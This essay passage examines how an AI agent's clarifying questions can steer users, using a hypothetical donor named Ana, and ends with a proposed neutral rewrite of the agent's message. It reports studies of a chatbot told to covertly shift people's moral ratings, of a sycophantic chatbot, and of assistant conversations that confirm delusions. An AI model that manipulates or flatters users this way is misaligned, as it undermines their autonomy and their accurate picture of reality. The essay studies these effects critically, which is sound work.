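Ana's agent could be a computer program. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude increasingly ask people what they want before answering, and researchers have begun to measure how these questions affect the people who reply. In none of the experiments below did an assistant tell someone that their principle and their judgment conflicted, so applying the results to Ana is again an inference.

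### Checking less after answering

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant's help, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat in Chicago. Each decision came with three firm requirements. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

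Every participant saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be working within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that they could install but would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

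| | Answered straight away | Asked two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Answering questions made people more likely to accept both good and bad answers. It doesn't seem to have made them worse at telling good answers from bad, since the gap between the acceptance rates for the two was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 percentage points).

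Some of that readiness was reasonable. The assistant used people's replies to fit its answer to their tastes, while the other group got one of two options at random. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11% of answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer.

People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a faulty answer when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in the part it hadn't asked about (43%). They felt better understood than the other group and saw less need to double-check, though their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher. They had nothing to lose by accepting a bad lock, so people spending their own money might check more carefully.

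The questions were about matters like who should install a lock, not conflicts of principle, but Ana could easily miss a similar mistake. Suppose she tells the agent to make the hospice an exception, and it replies, "Noted: places that helped your family come before your rule." That is a new principle, not an exception, and under it the agent would probably pay her old school too. The mistake is in the part she was asked about, but it comes with the hospice payment she wanted, so she may well approve it without noticing.

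### Changing only the question

Companies train assistants partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the company adjusts the assistant towards the ones they prefer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of the question people are asked changes which output they prefer.

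Participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid, gaining and losing points. They then compared pairs of short routes. A person could judge a route by the points it had earned so far, or by how good the driver's decisions were, which includes how well the route sets up the rest of the trip. Three groups of nine people saw the same routes with different questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
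- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to favour points so far. It raised the share of answers that fitted this standard from 54.8% to 65.2%.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to favour good decisions. The share that fitted this standard barely changed, at 68.7% compared with 69.9%.

The researchers voted to choose the two slanted questions they thought would work best, but only one worked. In a second version of the game, with ten people per group, neither of two slanted questions reliably moved answers towards the standard it was meant to favour, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved answers towards the other standard. If researchers who design such questions can't predict which way they will move answers, Ana's agent should be wary of its own guesses about words like "breaks".

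Even the one success is uncertain. The statistical tests used more than 400 answers per group, but only nine people gave those answers, which probably had a lot in common. The phrase "immediate outcomes" also changes what the question is about, so a shift of ten points is hardly surprising.

Showing people a score had a larger effect than any of the wordings. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed the points each route had earned. Nobody told participants to use this number, but 75.3% of answers fitted it, compared with 48.6% when the screen showed no score. An agent that tells Ana how many cases of malaria her 2,000 euros would prevent is also showing her a score. It measures only what matters under her rule, and there is no such number for what she owes the hospice.

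### Questions with an aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to change people's minds. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. After each rating, the participant chatted for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the chats were about the act, and four were about harmless topics such as whether cats are better than dogs.

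For the chats about the acts, the researchers' instructions called the chatbot an ethics coach with a "neutral position" but told it to "subtly influence" the person's rating. The chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, if the person had rated the act above 5, and harms and duties if the rating was below 5. It had to do this "through questions and comparisons", without revealing which way it was pushing.

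| | Average rating before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot moved ratings by about half a point in one direction and more than a point in the other, and the change was still there 14 to 16 days later. People found it no less likeable or convincing than the chatbot that talked about cats. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people didn't notice the influence, though people can notice that a chatbot is influencing them and still like it.

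The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which makes the results harder to interpret. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The researchers checked for this in the chats about other topics, where high and low ratings didn't change reliably within the session, so the immediate effect is probably real. But the high ratings fell over the next two weeks, so some of the lasting difference may be ordinary drift. Five minutes of discussion might also make people less extreme without any steering. No group discussed the acts with a chatbot that wasn't steering them, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the steering.

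The researchers also picked acts that people found moderately wrong and were only moderately sure about, but Ana may be much surer of her judgment about the hospice.

This shows that a message made up of polite questions can still steer people. But the assistant had been told to influence them, so the result doesn't show that ordinary clarifying questions move moral views by a point. An agent trying to get Ana to move the gift could ask whether the hospice has other donors and how she would feel about a child who missed treatment. Both questions are fair, but neither gives her any reason to keep paying.

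### Warning people

If questions can steer, one remedy is to tell people so. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about a chatbot that flattered its users. The 2,610 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat:

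- that the chatbot was AI, not human;
- that it was AI and might agree with them "even when you are wrong";
- the second warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner made no detectable difference. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less, find it less objective, and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw them were about as convinced they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

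The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the strongest warning, ratings of the chatbot's objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09. These drops are almost the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and their results for the second banner don't rule out a benefit of that size. A small protective effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

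This weakens one argument for telling Ana about a commission, because people who know they should discount what they hear don't necessarily manage it. The labels did make people less keen to come back, so disclosure may help Ana choose an adviser more than it helps her resist the one she has. She still has a right to know about the commission. But the agent can't make up for a slanted question by adding "this message may influence you".

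Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants might ask questions that help people reason, rather than immediately agreeing with them. That would avoid flattery, but Teng's chatbot also asked questions, so the assistant's aim and choice of questions would still need checking.

### One wording and many users

An assistant's habits matter more than one adviser's because the assistant repeats them with many more people. Suppose a habitual phrase leads two in every hundred people to keep a principle they would otherwise have changed. An adviser with 200 clients in Ana's position would sway four of them, while an assistant with 10 million such users would sway 200,000. If each of those 200,000 had a gift of 2,000 euros at stake, the phrase would redirect 400 million euros.

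Human advisers also have different habits. If half of them favour rules and half favour exceptions, their influence roughly cancels out across society, though it still affects each client. If everyone uses the same assistant, nothing cancels out its influence. A slanted question affects Ana equally whether the agent sends it to one person or to millions, but if it goes to millions, the hospice could lose many of its donors at once.

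Even a low rate adds up to many conversations when an assistant is widely used. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, they found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. The study didn't examine how assistants word questions, so it supports the point about scale but not any particular estimate of how much those questions lean.

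They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Zheng's participants were also more satisfied with the assistant whose questions led them to check less. A company that chose its wording by what users liked could therefore keep or even strengthen a lean without intending to.

A slant could also enter during training. If the people who compare outputs for a company all answer the same slanted question, the system may learn the slant and pass it on to every user, though none of them saw the question.

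On the other hand, a lean in wording is easier to detect with more people. Distinguishing a gap of two percentage points between wordings from chance would take about 4,800 people per wording. An adviser with 200 clients has too few, but a large company could assign wordings at random, count how many people resolve the conflict each way, and correct the wording for everyone.

The argument also assumes that the assistant leans the same way each time. Assistants write most messages from scratch and adapt them to the user, so Ana and her brother would rarely get identical sentences. If an assistant leans different ways in different conversations, the effects will partly cancel out, much as they do with human advisers. None of the studies here measured whether any assistant consistently favours principles or judgments.

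### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its assistants to behave, covers the risk of an assistant pursuing the wrong goal because of "misunderstanding the task". That is a reason to ask clarifying questions. The company revised the document in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention a clarification of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Ana's belief that all her gifts fit her rule is arguably such a premise.

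Other passages are about leaving the decision with the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, said assistants should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants its models to follow a chain of command, with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". A chain of command helps when a user and a developer want different things, but it doesn't help with Ana's conflict, because her rule and her gift both come from her.

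The word "agenda" covers an assistant's aim but not its effect. A rule against agendas would have stopped Teng's chatbot, but it would not stop an assistant with no view about hospices from writing, "Your hospice gift breaks your rule. Shall I move it?"

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer a more demanding standard. They see values as "something that each person must discover for themselves". On their scale for moral judgments, the assistant in the best conversations helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. This is close to what Ana needs, except that "discover" implies she already has an answer to find.

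### Rewriting Ana's message

Ana's agent can use this evidence to improve its question, starting from the ten-word message that offered to move the gift. Six changes to that message each address a different kind of push.

| Change | Push it should reduce | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Show both commitments, and why they disagree here | Treating the rule as the standard and the gift as a fault | 46 |
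| List all five resolutions | Implied advice, pressure to resolve the conflict, and having to explain a "no" | 39 |
| Vary the order | The advantage of coming first | 0 |
| Say why the agent is raising it | Guesses about what the agent wants, and its freedom to pick the conflict | 16 |
| Leave out interpretation | Threats to how Ana sees herself | 0 |
| Keep the answer open to revision | Hasty replies and misunderstandings | 18 |

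One version of the result would be:

"You've told me that each euro should go where it does the most good, and that 2,000 euros should go to the hospice that cared for your father. By my estimate, the money would do more good in a malaria programme, so I can't follow both. I'm asking about this payment because it's the largest one affected. I have no stake in your answer. You could make the hospice an exception; leave both as they are and tell me where to send this year's 2,000 euros; change the rule; tell me the two don't conflict; or move the gift to the malaria programme. You can change your answer until 30 March, and I'll confirm what I've understood before I pay anyone."

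**Showing both commitments.** The message puts the rule and the gift in the same kind of clause, so neither seems to violate the other. "I can't follow both" presents the conflict as the agent's practical problem, whereas "you're being inconsistent" would present it as a fault in Ana. The economists' reconciliation screens also showed both sides, but nobody has compared such a screen with a one-sided message while keeping everything else the same. The estimate still favours the rule a little, since it measures the gift by the rule's standard, but Ana needs it to see the conflict. A displayed score strongly affected people in the van game, so the agent should say "more good" and give exact figures only if she asks. This is the longest addition, and half of it is information she already has.

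**Listing the resolutions.** Ana can choose any of the five in a few words and doesn't have to defend her choice. The option to leave things alone probably matters, since people in the experiments on risk often took it, but those experiments always offered it, so they don't show what happens without it. Because the money still has to go somewhere, the message lets Ana decide about this year's payment without deciding about her rule. But five options take effort to compare, and a tired reader may pick the first or put off replying. "Tell me they don't conflict" could also tempt Ana to explain the problem away.

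**Varying the order.** Changing which commitment and which option come first protects clients as a group, though not Ana herself, who still sees one particular order. Suppose that being listed first gets an option 100 extra replies from every 1,000 clients. With a fixed order, all 100 go to the same resolution, but with a random order, each of the five gets about 20. The order still influences the same number of people, but no longer all in the same direction. The trolley experiments varied the order of whole cases, not of options in a list, so they support this step only indirectly. This step adds no words, and an assistant with many users can compare the replies to different orders to measure the effect. The only real drawback is that someone who gets a similar message every year may find the changing order irritating.

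**Saying why.** If the agent says why it raised this conflict, Ana doesn't have to guess its motives, and the agent commits itself to a rule for choosing conflicts that she can check. Ibrahim's experiment is only indirect evidence here, because it tested general warnings, not explanations of a particular message. One explanation the researchers suggest is that general warnings fail because they don't feel personally relevant, and a reason about Ana's own payment at least avoids that problem. The reason could still influence her slightly, since "the largest payment affected" makes the matter sound serious. The agent must also leave out "I have no stake" if it isn't true.

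**Leaving out interpretation.** The message doesn't tell Ana what the gift shows about her. McLellan's experiment on students' values offers some support for this, though his groups were small. Teng's results suggest that the agent should be just as careful with follow-up questions, since a comparison can imply an interpretation that the agent never states. Ana loses help in understanding the conflict. If she asks what the agent makes of it, refusing to answer would be evasive. The agent could describe the gift in two ways, as a debt of gratitude and as a departure from her aim of doing the most good, and ask whether either fits.

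**Keeping the answer open.** A deadline gives Ana time to reconsider a reply she sent from a train, but she may not use it unless something prompts her, since Zheng's participants checked less after they had answered questions. The agent should therefore confirm what it has understood by stating a consequence: "I'll pay the hospice each year as the only exception, so I'd turn down your old school." Ana is more likely to spot a mistake in that than in "I've noted your exception". Zheng and colleagues recommend similar prompts, which would send people back to their requirements after the assistant has replied, but they didn't test them. The confirmation also interrupts Ana a second time, and if she knows she can change her mind, she may think less carefully about her first reply.

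The new message has about 120 words. At 240 words a minute, Ana needs half a minute to read it, 27 seconds more than before. At 45 euros an hour, that extra time is worth about 34 cents. Under the asking rule, with 2,000 euros at stake, the extra reading is worthwhile if the new message lowers the chance of turning her answer by at least one in 6,000. Thinking about the options takes longer than reading them. If it takes her ten more minutes, the extra time is worth almost 8 euros in total, and the message has to lower that chance by about 0.4 percentage points.

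With only 50 euros at stake, the same ten minutes would be worthwhile only if the message lowered the chance by about 16 percentage points, more than the whole 15% assumed in the earlier examples. For a gift that small, the agent should follow an instruction Ana gave in advance or save the question for her January review.
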